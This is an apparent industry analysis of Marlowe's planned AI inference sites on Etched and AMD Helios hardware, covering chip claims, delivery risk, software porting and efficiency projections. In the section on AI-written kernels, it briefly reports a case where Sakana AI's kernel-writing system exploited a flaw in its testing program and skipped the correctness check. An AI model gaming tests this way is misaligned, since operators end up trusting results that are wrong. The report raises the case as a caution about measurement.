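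Etched's main performance claim is that its chip sustains more than 80% of its peak arithmetic speed on mixture-of-experts models with trillions of weights. Under heavy load, ordinary AI chips draw more power, heat up and slow their clocks, which Etched says often leaves them at less than half of their peak. At 80%, Etched's chip would have about 1.8 times the output of a chip with the same peak that sustained 45%. But Etched has not published its chip's peak, so the chip could still be slower than one that sustains 45% of a much higher peak.

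The power saving for a whole rack is also less than fourfold. Hamid, whose firm Kleiner Perkins invested in Etched, applies the fourfold figure only to the "dynamic" part of a chip's power, the part used for switching. Memory, network links and leakage through idle transistors also use power. If arithmetic accounted for half of a rack's consumption, quartering it would cut the total by 37.5% and raise output per watt to 1.6 times its previous level.

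Low voltage should help most with prefill and very large batches, where arithmetic limits speed. The coding company at Marlowe's first site may do little of either if its agents reuse most of their prompts. For that customer, Etched's memory system probably matters more than its low voltage.

### Shared memory and the 700-millisecond puzzle

Etched's chips have both HBM and the faster but much smaller SRAM. A private network lets each chip use the others' memory, which Etched calls "cluster scale memory". A user's long cache does not have to fit in one chip's memory, and many chips can read different parts of it at once. Etched says this gives the decode speed of SRAM-only machines without their shortage of memory. It has not published the capacity or bandwidth of each chip's HBM or SRAM.

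The two techniques probably belong to the same chip. Etched describes one system that handles both prefill and decode, and it mentions only one first-generation chip. Some reports suggest instead that each technique has its own chip. The Next Web's *Etched raises $700M at a $21B valuation led by Jane Street* refers to a low-voltage "prefill chip", and Mujtaba (2026), in *Etched Pulls 400+ Engineers From NVIDIA, TSMC & More*, assigns the techniques to separate processors.

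The only performance figure for the network comes from the Wall Street Journal. According to Deutscher's summary, Etched's network finishes some communication tasks in 700 milliseconds, compared with 4,000 for rival chips. The unit must be wrong. Chips that share a model typically exchange partial results twice in each layer, so a 94-layer model such as Qwen3-235B needs 188 exchanges per token, which would take more than two minutes at 700 milliseconds each.

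ServerNews' *Разработчик инференс-чипов Etched привлёк ещё $700 млн* (2026) relies on the same SiliconANGLE article but gives 700 milliseconds for Etched's network and 4 microseconds for its rivals', which would make Etched's 175,000 times slower. Both versions would make sense if the original figures were 700 and 4,000 nanoseconds, since 4,000 nanoseconds is 4 microseconds. The 188 exchanges would then take about 0.13 milliseconds on Etched's network and 0.75 milliseconds on a rival's.

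A gain of that size would matter much more to some customers than to others. If the 100 GB example model had 94 layers and were spread over eight chips with the memory speed of Nvidia's Rubin, reading the weights would take about 0.66 milliseconds per token. A single user would get a token every 1.41 milliseconds with the slower network and every 0.79 milliseconds with the faster one, which is 1.8 times the speed. If users' caches filled the memory, reading alone would take about 15 milliseconds per step, and the faster network would save only 4% of the time. Etched's network therefore looks most valuable to customers who pay for quick answers, such as trading firms.

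### What Etched has delivered

Etched's first customer is Jane Street, a trading firm. It received a rack in July 2026 and in August led a $700 million investment in Etched at a $21 billion valuation. Sacra's *Etched* puts the valuation at $5 billion in December 2025, so it roughly quadrupled in eight months.

The engineering record behind that price is good but short. Earlier in 2026, TSMC delivered the first chips, made with its N4P process, an improved version of its five-nanometre technology. They worked at the first attempt, an achievement for a company that had never made a chip, since new chips often need at least one corrected version, which can take months. Sequoia Capital reports that Etched then had its first cluster running a range of models within 40 days. Etched has also opened a factory in Taiwan and built a 2-megawatt cluster at its San Jose headquarters, where prospective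 customers can test the chips. Marlowe's first site, at several tens of megawatts, would be at least ten times the size of that cluster when full.

Accounts of Jane Street's use of the rack vary with the speaker's stake in Etched. Hamid writes that the firm is "already running production workloads". Etched says in its press release that the firm is "actively deploying" the technology. Jane Street is the most restrained, saying that it has tested the chip, is pleased with early results and has a rack running in its data centre. The Next Web points out that Jane Street invested in Etched before it became a customer, so its order is weaker evidence than one from a buyer with no stake in the company.

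Etched has more than $1 billion in customer contracts, a figure it gave in June and repeated in August when it announced its first delivery. If an Etched rack cost about as much as one of AMD's, $1 billion would buy about 200 racks. Etched describes its other customers only as AI companies and clouds, and has not made clear whether Marlowe is one of them.

Before August, eWeek's *Etched’s AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* noted that the company had not named customers, disclosed contract terms or released third-party benchmarks. Jane Street has since been named as a customer, but the contract terms and third-party benchmarks are still not public. In June Etched promised a performance update over the summer, but its August announcement described performance only in phrases such as "best in class". Since then, there have been no public performance figures and no news of a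 second named customer taking delivery.

Nvidia very probably did not invest in Etched's $300 million round in July, although Deutscher writes that it did and ServerNews repeats this. A stake could give Nvidia some influence over a supplier that Marlowe chose as an alternative. Sequoia Capital, which led the round, names the other investors as Jane Street, Andreessen Horowitz, Diffusion and SK Hynix. Dina (2026), in *Etched raises $300M at a $10.3B valuation, SK Hynix in*, calls Etched a rival of Nvidia and presents the memory maker SK Hynix as the new strategic backer. Etched's list of investors in August also leaves Nvidia out, though it may not be complete.

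SK Hynix's stake is useful because the company is one of the few that make HBM. Etched and Marlowe also appear to share an investor. Axios' *Pro Rata Premium First Look* (2026) lists Neo in Etched's August round, and a fund of that name took part in Marlowe's.

### AMD's Helios rack

AMD's machine is far better documented. Helios is the company's first complete AI rack, and AMD publishes the design so that server makers such as Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro can build it. According to AMD's specification, a rack holds 18 computing trays, each with four MI455X GPUs and one AMD "Venice" server processor, plus six trays of switches that connect the GPUs. AMD also supplies the network chips. Three per GPU carry traffic between racks, and others connect the rack to outside networks.

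| | Whole rack | Share per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Memory (HBM4) | 31 TB | 432 GB |
| Memory speed | 1,670 TB per second | 23.3 TB per second |
| Peak arithmetic with one-byte numbers | 1.4 million trillion operations per second | about 19,400 trillion |
| Links between GPUs in the rack | 260 TB per second | 3.6 TB per second |
| Links to other racks | 43 TB per second | 0.6 TB per second |
| Power | up to 246 kW | 3.4 kW |
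| Reported price | $5–5.5 million | $69,000–76,000 |

The price comes from Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse*, and AMD has not confirmed it.

The MI455X's memory is its most impressive feature for inference. With 8,000 tokens of text per user, the chip in the earlier example could serve 46 users of the 100 GB model and produce about 1,900 tokens a second. One MI455X could serve 166 users and produce about 8,900 tokens a second, or about 54 per user. These rates are upper limits because they assume the chip always reads its memory at full speed.

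In November 2026 AMD added a second GPU for the same rack, the MI450X. *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026) reports that it has the same arithmetic units and memory speed as the first GPU but only 288 GB of memory, and that AMD has not disclosed a price or delivery date. In the same example, the MI450X would hold 94 users and produce about 7,600 tokens a second, which is 85% of the first GPU's output, but each user would get tokens 50% faster.

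That is a bargain only if the discount is large enough. At the $15 per gigabyte that Wei and colleagues estimated for HBM, the missing 144 GB would cost $2,160, only about 3% of a GPU's share of the rack price. HBM4 surely costs more than that, but AMD would have to cut the price by much more than 3% to make up for a 15% loss of output. The MI450X makes more sense for short texts or for customers who value speed. Marlowe has not said which of the two it will buy.

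A GPU's links to the rest of the rack run at less than a sixth of the speed of its own memory. Mixture-of-experts models use these links constantly because each token's data has to reach the GPUs that hold the experts it needs. AMD runs UALink, an open standard for connecting accelerators, over Ethernet, the usual network in data centres. Fierce Network's *AMD's Helios bets AI networking on open Ethernet* (2026) notes that this lets operators manage the rack with tools they already know. But Shilov (2026), in *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects*, warned that Ethernet's drawbacks could limit performance. Etched instead designed a private network to cut delays.

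Helios racks also need a building that can power and cool them. ABI Research (2026) describes a reference design that AMD produced with Schneider Electric, a maker of electrical equipment, for racks of up to 246 kilowatts and clusters of up to 10.4 megawatts, or about 42 racks. Data Center Frontier's *AMD Helios Takes AI Infrastructure Fight to Rack Scale* adds that the design covers liquid cooling and power distribution. Having a ready-made design helps a company with about 30 employees. A 30-megawatt site could hold about 120 racks, or 8,800 GPUs, before allowing for the power that cooling uses.

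### AMD's performance claims

In AMD's most specific result, from October 2026, its engineers measured 21,333 tokens per second per GPU on DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. AMD claims that this is up to 30% more than Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, based on Nvidia's published result in MLPerf, the industry's standard set of performance tests.

Peddie cautions that AMD ran the test itself, did not submit the result to MLPerf, and used the "offline" version of the test. In that version, all the requests are available from the start and nobody is waiting for an answer, so the operator can use whatever batch size gives the highest total throughput. The machine with the highest offline throughput may not have the highest throughput when answers must arrive within a time limit.

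The result also shows how far even good hardware is from its arithmetic limits. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion weights per token, which takes about 74 billion operations. At 21,333 tokens a second, that is about 1,600 trillion operations a second, or about 8% of the MI455X's peak with one-byte numbers and 4% with half-byte ones. Processing prompts and using the cache add to this, but the total was probably under a fifth of the peak. Etched's claim of 80% would be surprising for ordinary decode, so it presumably describes prefill, or a chip with much more memory speed for each unit of arithmetic.

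AMD's specification gives the MI455X a lead of up to 6% over a Rubin GPU in memory speed, but in November the company claimed up to 20% for the whole rack. The MI455X reads 23.3 terabytes a second, so the first claim implies 22 for Rubin and the second about 19.4. Hadidi also used about 19 for Rubin, which suggests that AMD compared its chip first with an early Rubin specification and later with the systems Nvidia submitted for testing. AMD has also raised its own figure since October 2025, when AMD (2025) promised 1,400 terabytes a second per rack, about a sixth less than it now specifies.

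When it launched Helios in July, AMD also claimed up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's Rubin rack. That figure is the most relevant to Marlowe's business, but it depends on prices that neither company publishes, and it is well short of a doubling.

### Large buyers and the question of a delay

Fierce Network lists the main buyers. OpenAI has agreed to take 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs over several generations, and Meta has agreed to take 6 gigawatts of a custom version. Anthropic has agreed to take up to 2 gigawatts, starting in the first half of 2027. Microsoft will install Helios in its cloud, and Oracle plans to deploy 50,000 GPUs, enough for nearly 700 racks. Most of these figures are maximums that depend on milestones. AMD has also promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic as part of their deal, so it is partly financing its own customer. Even so, five of the world's largest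 users of AI hardware have examined Helios and chosen to buy it.

In February 2026 The Next Platform (2026) asked Forrest Norrod, a senior AMD executive, about a reported delay and heat problems with AMD's racks. He replied, "We have no significant thermal issue", and said the racks were on track. *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported in July that shipments would begin by the end of the third quarter. ABI Research, writing about the same launch, expected only engineering samples in the second half of 2026, with mass production from the second quarter of 2027.

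AMD met its own schedule, at least for the first machines. 杨 (2026), in *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量*, reports that chief executive Lisa Su told investors in November that volume shipments of the MI455X had started in the third quarter and that the first Helios racks were running at Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Peddie reports that Supermicro began shipping Helios systems in early November. Much of the early use may be testing, however. 박 (2026), in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장*, cites a Reuters report that Meta was still testing early systems.

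Volume is harder to judge, because AMD doesn't publish unit sales. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports a record $8.5 billion in data centre revenue for the third quarter, but that includes ordinary server processors. AMD expects its total revenue to rise from $13.4 billion in the third quarter to about $17 billion in the fourth. If the whole increase came from Helios racks at the reported price, it would pay for 650 to 720 of them, which would draw about 170 megawatts. One gigawatt needs about 4,000 racks, and AMD has spoken of several gigawatts within a year.

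So most of the deliveries must come in 2027. ABI Research was too pessimistic about the first racks, but its date may be about right for when a small customer can expect to get a hundred of them.

### How the two compare

Helios is the safer purchase on most counts. It can both train and run models, so if Marlowe lost a customer, it could rent the racks to almost anyone who needs AI computing. Etched's racks suit only inference customers whose models Marlowe or Etched has already adapted to the chip. Lenders care about this difference because a machine with many possible users is better collateral.

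AMD's technology is also far more mature. The company has sold several earlier generations of data centre GPUs, and five large customers are now finding the faults in Helios before Marlowe's racks arrive. The only outside user Etched has named is Jane Street, which runs one rack for its own staff. Marlowe would be serving another company's customers around the clock from a building full of racks, and faults that appear once a month in one rack will appear several times a day across a hundred.

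AMD and Etched are more evenly matched on supply. A 30-megawatt order is about 0.2% of the 14 gigawatts that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic may take from AMD. AMD could easily fit in such a small order when production runs smoothly, but it could just as easily postpone the order when production runs into trouble. If Etched charged as much per kilowatt as AMD, a 30-megawatt site would cost over $600 million, which is more than half the value of all the contracts Etched has announced. Etched therefore has a strong reason to put Marlowe near the front of the queue, but it has a new factory and no record of making racks in quantity.

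Changes in model design would affect Etched differently depending on the change. A model with a much smaller cache would make arithmetic more important, which should suit Etched's low-voltage circuits. Smaller experts would be less of a problem than they might seem, since Etched describes its arithmetic units as "splittable", which presumably means that a small calculation doesn't have to occupy a whole unit. An entirely new operation or number format would be a greater risk for Etched. AMD's GPUs can run almost anything, if slowly, and thousands of programmers will be working on the problem for AMD's other customers, whereas with Etched's chip Marlowe would depend on one start-up's engineers.

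Etched responds to changing models by building new hardware quickly. It is working on three generations at once, and Uberti has promised that the next rack will arrive much faster than the first, which took three years. Sequoia Capital writes that it invested mainly for the later generations. This pace helps Etched more than it helps a customer like Marlowe that fills its first site with first-generation racks, because a much better rack a year later would lower the price Marlowe can charge for the old ones.

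Etched's remaining advantage is that it could deliver a larger gain than AMD. AMD claims an edge of about 30% over Nvidia, which Nvidia could erase by discounting its racks. Etched is aiming for "multiple times" the arithmetic density of other chips. The Etched site is therefore more likely than the AMD site to let Marlowe undercut conventional clouds by a wide margin, though it also carries a greater risk of falling short of expectations.

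### What a delay at either supplier would mean

The first site is due in December 2026, only five months after Etched shipped its first rack. It seems more likely than not that a few racks will be serving the coding company by then, which would technically meet the date. A full site by then seems very unlikely, because Etched has announced only one delivery. The number of racks in service by the spring will be a better measure of progress than the opening date.

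With a delay of a few months, Marlowe would lose its first income and, perhaps more importantly, its head start in learning how the racks behave under a real workload. The coding company needs computing power now and could sign with another provider. If the Etched site were delayed until the AMD site was due, Marlowe's small staff would have to bring two unfamiliar kinds of machine into service at once.

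The AMD site has a more credible supplier but little slack in its schedule. It is due in the second quarter of 2027, when ABI Research expects mass production to be just starting. Anthropic's first gigawatt is also due to begin by then, and AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) says OpenAI's deployments will accelerate throughout the year. If racks are scarce, Marlowe will be competing for them with companies that order thousands. A delay of one or two quarters is quite possible even if AMD's production goes broadly to plan.

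Such a delay would do less harm to Marlowe's reputation, since AMD's other customers would be waiting too. But Marlowe would depend on Etched's racks alone for longer. It could buy Nvidia racks instead, but it would have to rework a hall planned around Helios and rely on the supplier whose prices it set out to beat.

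## The software work that unfamiliar chips need

Almost every new language model runs on Nvidia racks from the day of its release. On other chips, like those Marlowe plans to use, somebody usually has to write software first. Lewis and Srinivasan believe this work, more than any weakness in the other chips, keeps buyers with Nvidia.

They formed that view at Microsoft, where engineers prioritized Nvidia's GPUs. Some of the company's underused processors from other makers could not run newly released models at all, according to Peddie. Lewis, quoted by Nexithon Technologies, says "you have to go do the work" to get tokens from a new chip, because plugging it in is not enough.

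Microsoft's engineers may have been right to focus on Nvidia chips. Suppose those chips provide 90% of a fleet's output. Making them 10% faster adds 9% to the total, while the same improvement on the other chips adds 1%. A sensible manager therefore assigns engineers to the Nvidia chips, and the others fall further behind. A company that owns only Etched and AMD racks has an incentive to improve those chips instead, which is a better argument for Marlowe than the idle chips are.

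An outside account of Microsoft's experience supports the founders only in part. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, write that Microsoft dropped AMD after the MI300X, a GPU from 2023, and skipped the next two models. They blame poor software, but also unreliable memory chips from Samsung, which better software would not have fixed. Microsoft has since returned to AMD for Helios.

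### What CUDA does

Nvidia introduced CUDA, its system for programming its GPUs, in 2007. CUDA includes an extension of the C++ programming language, a compiler that translates programs into the chip's instructions, libraries of ready-made kernels for common operations, and tools for finding errors and slow code. It officially supports only Nvidia's chips.

Most AI researchers never write CUDA code. They describe a model in PyTorch, which calls a kernel for each operation and can in principle call another company's kernels instead of Nvidia's. The dependence on Nvidia comes from the kernels. Researchers usually develop new models on Nvidia hardware, so fast Nvidia kernels often exist before anyone outside the team has seen the model.

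AMD's counterpart is ROCm. It includes a language so close to CUDA that a program can translate much of the code automatically, but the result may run slowly. One reason is that GPUs run calculations in groups that all follow the same instruction, and the group size can differ between chips. Nvidia uses groups of 32, while AMD's earlier data centre GPUs use groups of 64, so a kernel written for groups of 32 can leave half of each AMD group idle. AMD has switched to 32 in the MI455X, the GPU in Helios, and Shan and colleagues point out several other features that now closely resemble Nvidia's. These similarities should make it easier to adapt Nvidia kernels for Marlowe's second site.

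### Putting one new model on a new chip

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model from April 2026, shows what engineers face. It uses 13 billion of its 284 billion weights for each token. Its 43 layers alternate between three kinds of attention, the operation that relates a token to earlier ones using their stored keys and values. The layers are also connected in an unusual way. AMD found that each of these choices broke an assumption in Megatron-LM, a widely used program for training models. Inference software performs the same operations, so it must handle most of the same new features.

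The work begins with the compiler, which the chip maker builds once for each family of chips, though a new kind of operation can expose faults in it later. Chips sold under one brand can belong to different families. AMD's MI455X has a completely different instruction set from its predecessor, the MI355X, so AMD needs separate kernels for each and has to test both. Nvidia's Rubin, by contrast, is very similar to the generation before it. Much of the public evidence about AMD's software concerns the MI355X, and only some of that software work will carry over to Marlowe's racks.

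The next step is to write and tune the kernels. The chip maker's library already includes ordinary matrix multiplication, but DeepSeek's three kinds of attention need new or modified kernels. Even familiar operations may need retuning, because a kernel that is fast for a few large experts can be slow for hundreds of small ones.

The engineers then have to settle the number format. Many models now store each weight in four bits, which can represent only the sizes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign. To cover a wider range, the chip multiplies each block of weights by a shared scale. Two versions of this idea compete:

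- **MXFP4**, an open standard, has one scale for every 32 weights, and the scale must be a power of two. It takes 4.25 bits per weight on average.
- **NVFP4**, Nvidia's version, has one scale for every 16 weights and allows values between the powers of two. It takes about 4.5 bits per weight.

If the largest weight in a block is 7, MXFP4 has to store it as 6 or 8, an error of 14%. NVFP4, Nvidia's format, can use a scale of 1.125 and store it as 6.75, an error of under 4%. NVFP4 is quickly becoming the usual format for four-bit models. The MI355X handles only MXFP4, so engineers had to convert NVFP4 models and check that they still gave good answers. The MI455X handles both formats, so Marlowe won't need to convert these models for it.

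A large model also has to be divided between chips. Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion weights, takes about 530 GB in MXFP4, more than the 432 GB of memory on one MI455X. Each way of dividing it creates different traffic between the chips, and during decode the chips have to finish exchanging results before the next step can begin.

The serving program sits above all this. It collects requests, forms batches, manages the caches and decides when a new prompt may interrupt answers already in progress. The two leading open programs are vLLM and SGLang. AMD's *Kimi K2.5 / K2.6 / K2.7-Code in MXFP4 Set a New Benchmark* (2026) shows how many parts need work for a single family of models. After tuning the attention kernels, AMD's engineers had to work on the experts' matrix multiplications, the exchanges between chips and the scheduling of prefill and decode.

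The engineers must also check the model's answers. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders and round along the way, so small differences in output are normal. A faulty kernel can also make the answers slightly worse even though the text still reads well, so testers compare the model's scores on a large set of questions with its scores on a trusted machine. Later updates to the serving program, the compiler or the chip's drivers can undo any of this work, so someone has to keep running the tests and repairing what breaks.

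| Step | Mostly once per family of chips | Again for each new model |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Translation into the chip's instructions | Repairs when a new operation exposes a fault |
| Kernels | Common operations | New kinds of attention, new sizes of expert |
| Number format | Support in the chip and its libraries | Conversion of the weights |
| Division between chips | Routines for exchanging data | The best layout for that model |
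| Serving program | A version that works with the chip | Batch sizes and scheduling |
| Accuracy | The testing system | A full set of tests, repeated after updates |

Chip makers do most of the work in the middle column, because they cannot sell a chip without it. An operator like Marlowe can contribute to the work in the right-hand column, which must be repeated for every model its customers adopt.

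The porting work also grows with every kind of chip. Three customers with two models each need six ports if each model runs on one kind of chip, but twelve if Marlowe wants the option of routing any request to either Etched's or AMD's hardware. With about 30 employees, Marlowe has a good reason to keep each customer on one kind of chip at first, even though flexible routing is part of its pitch.

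### AMD's software in 2026

AMD's software has improved a great deal. In April 2025, SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the 2026 article on CUDA, reported that AMD still lacked good support for several inference features, including the separation of prefill from decode. Its analysts had earlier given AMD a 0% chance of closing the gap with Nvidia. By July 2026 they gave it a "great chance" if AMD could manufacture Helios smoothly and find more GPUs for its own programmers.

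The best evidence for this change is how quickly AMD now supports new models. SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, a public benchmark that tracks how fast popular models run on different chips over time. For DeepSeek-R1, AMD's systems that run prefill and decode separately were many months behind Nvidia's, and AMD published its first such setup on InferenceX only in January 2026. For MiniMax-M3, which came out around June, AMD had one ready on release day. AMD writes that it took the lead on that model within days and that Nvidia then caught up quickly.

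But running a model on the first day is easier than running it well. In early 2026, changes to AMD's kernels and to vLLM made Kimi K2.5 up to 18 times faster for each user in less than 30 days. In the worst case, early users therefore got about one-eighteenth of the speed they would have a month later.

We can estimate how much output an operator loses to delays like this. Suppose a customer changes models every six months and the racks average half their normal output for the first month after each change. The operator loses about 8% of its output. If the tuning takes three months instead, the loss is 25%. Fast porting is therefore useful even to a company whose finished software is no better than anyone else's.

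AMD is further behind Nvidia in software testing than in speed. Open-source projects like vLLM can make a test "gating", which means a change must pass it before anyone can add that change to the shared code. AMD aimed for at least 90% of Nvidia's coverage in vLLM's gating tests by its July conference. Shan and colleagues report that progress went backwards shortly before the event, after AMD's managers took computing clusters away from the team. AMD also had none of Nvidia's coverage in nightly tests of its network card with Kubernetes, the software that manages most large inference installations. It missed its July target for nightly vLLM and SGLang tests on the MI455X as well, and the new target was October.

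These gaps matter more to a company that sells inference around the clock than to a team running benchmarks. The company has to install updates without breaking its customers' service, and if the updates are poorly tested, it has to find the faults itself. Marlowe could make money by doing this work well, but that is a less glamorous advantage than the one its founders describe, and AMD is trying to make the work unnecessary.

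Progress on AMD is also concentrated in popular open models, because many people want them and InferenceX measures them. A customer that has changed a model's design, or built its own, gets much less help from public work. Etched has no comparable public record.

### AI systems that write kernels

The most serious objection to Marlowe's premise is that this software work may soon take little human labour. 新浪网's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told investors before its planned stock market listing that Claude Mythos Preview had brought one of the company's own models to a usable speed on AMD's MI355X in about three days. Anthropic said Claude wrote or adapted nearly 100% of the kernels with little human help. It compared this with the traditional method, which usually takes dozens of engineers 6 to 12 months. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic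 says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, concludes that CUDA matters less if AI can write the code that ties models to Nvidia.

Tom Brown, who runs Anthropic's computing, had told a similar story at AMD's conference in July. According to 李, in *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, one engineer set Claude to work on a single AMD rack before a weekend. By Monday it had a chart showing performance climbing throughout the weekend. This is probably the same work, because the chip and timing are so similar.

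The three days of work covered only prompt processing, or prefill, for one model, according to a footnote in Anthropic's investor material, though 李 describes the weekend's result as a complete port. The work did not cover decode, where small, frequent exchanges between chips make tuning harder. Decode probably matters most at Marlowe's first site, because coding agents that reuse their prompts spend most of their time in decode.

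Anthropic also has reasons to make porting sound easy. It sells Claude to programmers, and AMD may invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. But companies can face lawsuits for misleading investors. Anthropic has also agreed to take up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, which it probably wouldn't have done if it expected a year of trouble with each new model.

Early in 2025, AI systems were still poor at this work. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write faster replacements for 250 pieces of PyTorch code on Nvidia GPUs. Even the best models wrote a correct program that matched PyTorch's speed in less than 20% of cases. Chris Ré, the Stanford researcher who advises Marlowe, co-wrote the paper, so the company has known from the start that AI might be able to do this work.

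Another early experiment showed how measurements of such results can mislead. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI-written kernels were typically 10 to 100 times faster than common PyTorch operations. It soon admitted that the system had found a flaw in the testing program and, in some cases, had avoided the check for correct answers. Models have improved greatly since then, but a kernel that passes its test with wrong answers is still worse than a slow one, because the operator may not notice the errors.

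Chip makers now distribute tools of this kind themselves. AMD's *GEAK V3* describes an agent that plans its changes, finds the relevant tests in a large body of code, and improves kernels in three programming languages. Another AMD agent, Hyperloom, works on a whole inference system, from measuring where the time goes to checking the new kernels. AMD claims it does in hours what took specialists weeks, and the latest version of ROCm lets developers use it with vLLM and SGLang. The start-up Infinity is developing an agent called Ignition, which it promises will get models running on any maker's chips in days, according to Dina (2026), in *Infinity raises $15M to make any AI chip inference-ready*.

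### How much of the work becomes cheap

Writing kernels is only one row of the table, and speeding it up does not by itself shorten the other steps. Suppose writing and tuning kernels takes 60% of a 12-month port, and AI makes that part 60 times faster. The other 40% still takes nearly five months, so the whole port is only about 2.4 times faster. This estimate is pessimistic, because agents can also help with scheduling, layouts and tests. But it shows why a three-day result for one stage of one model does not mean every port will take three days.

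Agents also need chips to test on, because running a kernel is the only reliable way to find out whether it is fast. Shan and colleagues name this as one of AMD's two main risks. An engineer working on inference across several machines used to need a couple of servers, but can now run dozens of agents, each of which needs GPUs for its tests. AMD expected to add about 8,000 GPUs for its programmers in the second half of 2026. Even then, its programmers would have less than a tenth of the stable capacity that Nvidia gives its own.

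Marlowe will have its own supply of GPUs. A 30-megawatt site could hold 120 Helios racks. If Marlowe set aside 3 of them, its agents would have 216 GPUs, and the site would lose 2.5% of its output. Many start-ups that sell only software can't match that, but Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft could provide many times as many GPUs.

The evidence so far also comes mainly from AMD and Nvidia hardware. Shan and colleagues think AMD is well placed for AI-written software because its compiler and most of its kernels are open, so an agent can read thousands of working examples. A new chip like Etched's has no such public examples. Etched can give an agent its manuals and its own code, and a capable model may need little more. Still, porting to Etched will probably stay expensive for longer than porting to AMD.

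Quick porting would also help Marlowe by removing a customer's main reason for staying with Nvidia. If moving a model takes a week, customers can choose their computing by price, and more of them will consider Etched or AMD. But they will also find it easy to leave Marlowe for another seller, or to buy AMD racks themselves.

### Who else does this work

Chip makers have the strongest reason to do this work, since better software raises the value of every chip they sell. Etched has more than 400 employees, who design its chips, racks and software together, and it is unlikely to leave one of its first large installations to 30 people at Marlowe. AMD has a much larger software operation.

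Large customers do this work themselves. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta adapted its training systems to AMD's GPUs. Meta runs a mixed fleet of Nvidia, AMD and its own chips, partly to cut costs and partly to avoid relying on one supplier. The paper has 58 authors, nearly twice as many people as Marlowe employs. Microsoft, where Marlowe's founders saw the problem, could also solve it without Marlowe. It plans to make its own Maia chip the main one for running AI models, according to *Microsoft weans itself off Nvidia chips with home-grown alternative* (McCallion, 2026).

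SiliconANGLE's *Gimlet Labs nabs $300M for its disaggregated inference platform* (2026) reports that Microsoft's venture fund, M12, has also invested in Gimlet Labs. The people who develop vLLM and SGLang give away much of what a small operator could otherwise charge for. Every AMD improvement that reaches those programs is available to Marlowe's competitors on the same day.

Whether a customer should do its own porting depends mainly on its size. A Helios rack at the reported price costs about $1 million a year if the buyer spreads the cost over five years. If a team of 20 specialists costs $20 million a year and raises output by 20%, it pays for itself at about 100 racks, ignoring electricity, because the customer avoids buying 20 more. Anthropic's first gigawatt of AMD hardware will need about 4,000 racks, which is easily enough to justify such a team. A company that needs only ten racks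 should let someone else do the porting, because its own team would save it only about $2 million a year.

One hundred Helios racks draw about 25 megawatts, roughly as much as one Marlowe site. On these assumptions, Marlowe's own software team would only just pay for itself at the first site. The advantage becomes substantial when the same work serves several sites with similar chips, but Marlowe's first two sites have different chips.

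If AI cuts the cost of the team to $2 million, the threshold drops to about ten racks. Many more customers could then manage their own software, and those that still chose Marlowe would do so mainly for its power supply, access to scarce racks and willingness to run them. They might also pay for a contractual guarantee of speed and reliability, which neither an open-source project nor a coding agent can offer.

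The founders' premise was probably right about AMD in 2023, and it is still largely right about chips as new as Etched's. For popular open models on AMD's GPUs, the software gap now lasts days or weeks, so Marlowe would have to beat competitors to each new model. How much it earns from being early depends on its contracts. If customers pay by the token, Marlowe keeps the gain from each improvement until competitors cut their prices, but customers who rent whole racks at a fixed price get most of the gain themselves.

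## The claim of two to three times more output per watt and per dollar

According to Peddie, Marlowe estimates that improvements of 10% to 20% in each layer of its infrastructure could combine to give two to three times as many tokens per watt and per dollar as a conventional GPU cloud. *Accel Leads a $277 Million Seed Round for Marlowe* lists the layers as chips, networking, power management and software. Marlowe hopes to share the gains with its customers.

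The figure is a projection that Marlowe announced before any of its sites was running, and no public measurements support it. It is also unclear which GPUs, AI model and response speed the comparison assumes, and the result depends heavily on all three.

### The arithmetic of stacked gains

If every gain applies in full, four layers at 10% each multiply output by 1.1⁴ = 1.46, and four at 20% each multiply it by 1.2⁴ = 2.07. The four named layers therefore reach the bottom of the claimed range only if each one gains the maximum 20%. At 10% per layer, doubling output takes about seven layers and tripling it takes about twelve. At 20% per layer, tripling takes about six.

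| Layers | 10% each | 15% each | 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.75 | 2.07 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 2.01 | 2.49 |
| 6 | 1.77 | 2.31 | 2.99 |
| 7 | 1.95 | 2.66 | 3.58 |
| 12 | 3.14 | 5.35 | 8.92 |

Peddie's list of what Marlowe plans to work on has five items, because it divides software into adapting the models and routing the requests. Five layers that each add 15% would double output. A more generous reading is that each layer cuts the cost of a token by 10% to 20%. A 20% cut raises output per dollar by 25%, so four such cuts give 2.44 times the output and five give 3.05. A threefold gain is therefore arithmetically possible, but only if all five layers achieve the full 20% cut and their gains never overlap.

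### When gains multiply and when they don't

Gains multiply when each improves a separate factor. Suppose better cooling lets 10% more of a site's electricity reach the racks, better software gets 20% more tokens from each busy rack, and better scheduling keeps the racks busy for 20% more of the day. The site then produces 1.1 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.58 times as many tokens from the same electricity.

Gains in parts of the same job do not multiply. Suppose one step of decode takes 10 milliseconds, with 6 for reading memory, 2 for exchanging data between chips and 2 for software overhead. Making all three parts 20% faster shortens the step to 8.3 milliseconds, a gain of 20%, whereas multiplying the three gains would give 73%. Making only the network 20% faster gains about 3%. If the chips exchange data while they read memory, a faster network gains nothing, because the exchange already finishes before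 the reading does.

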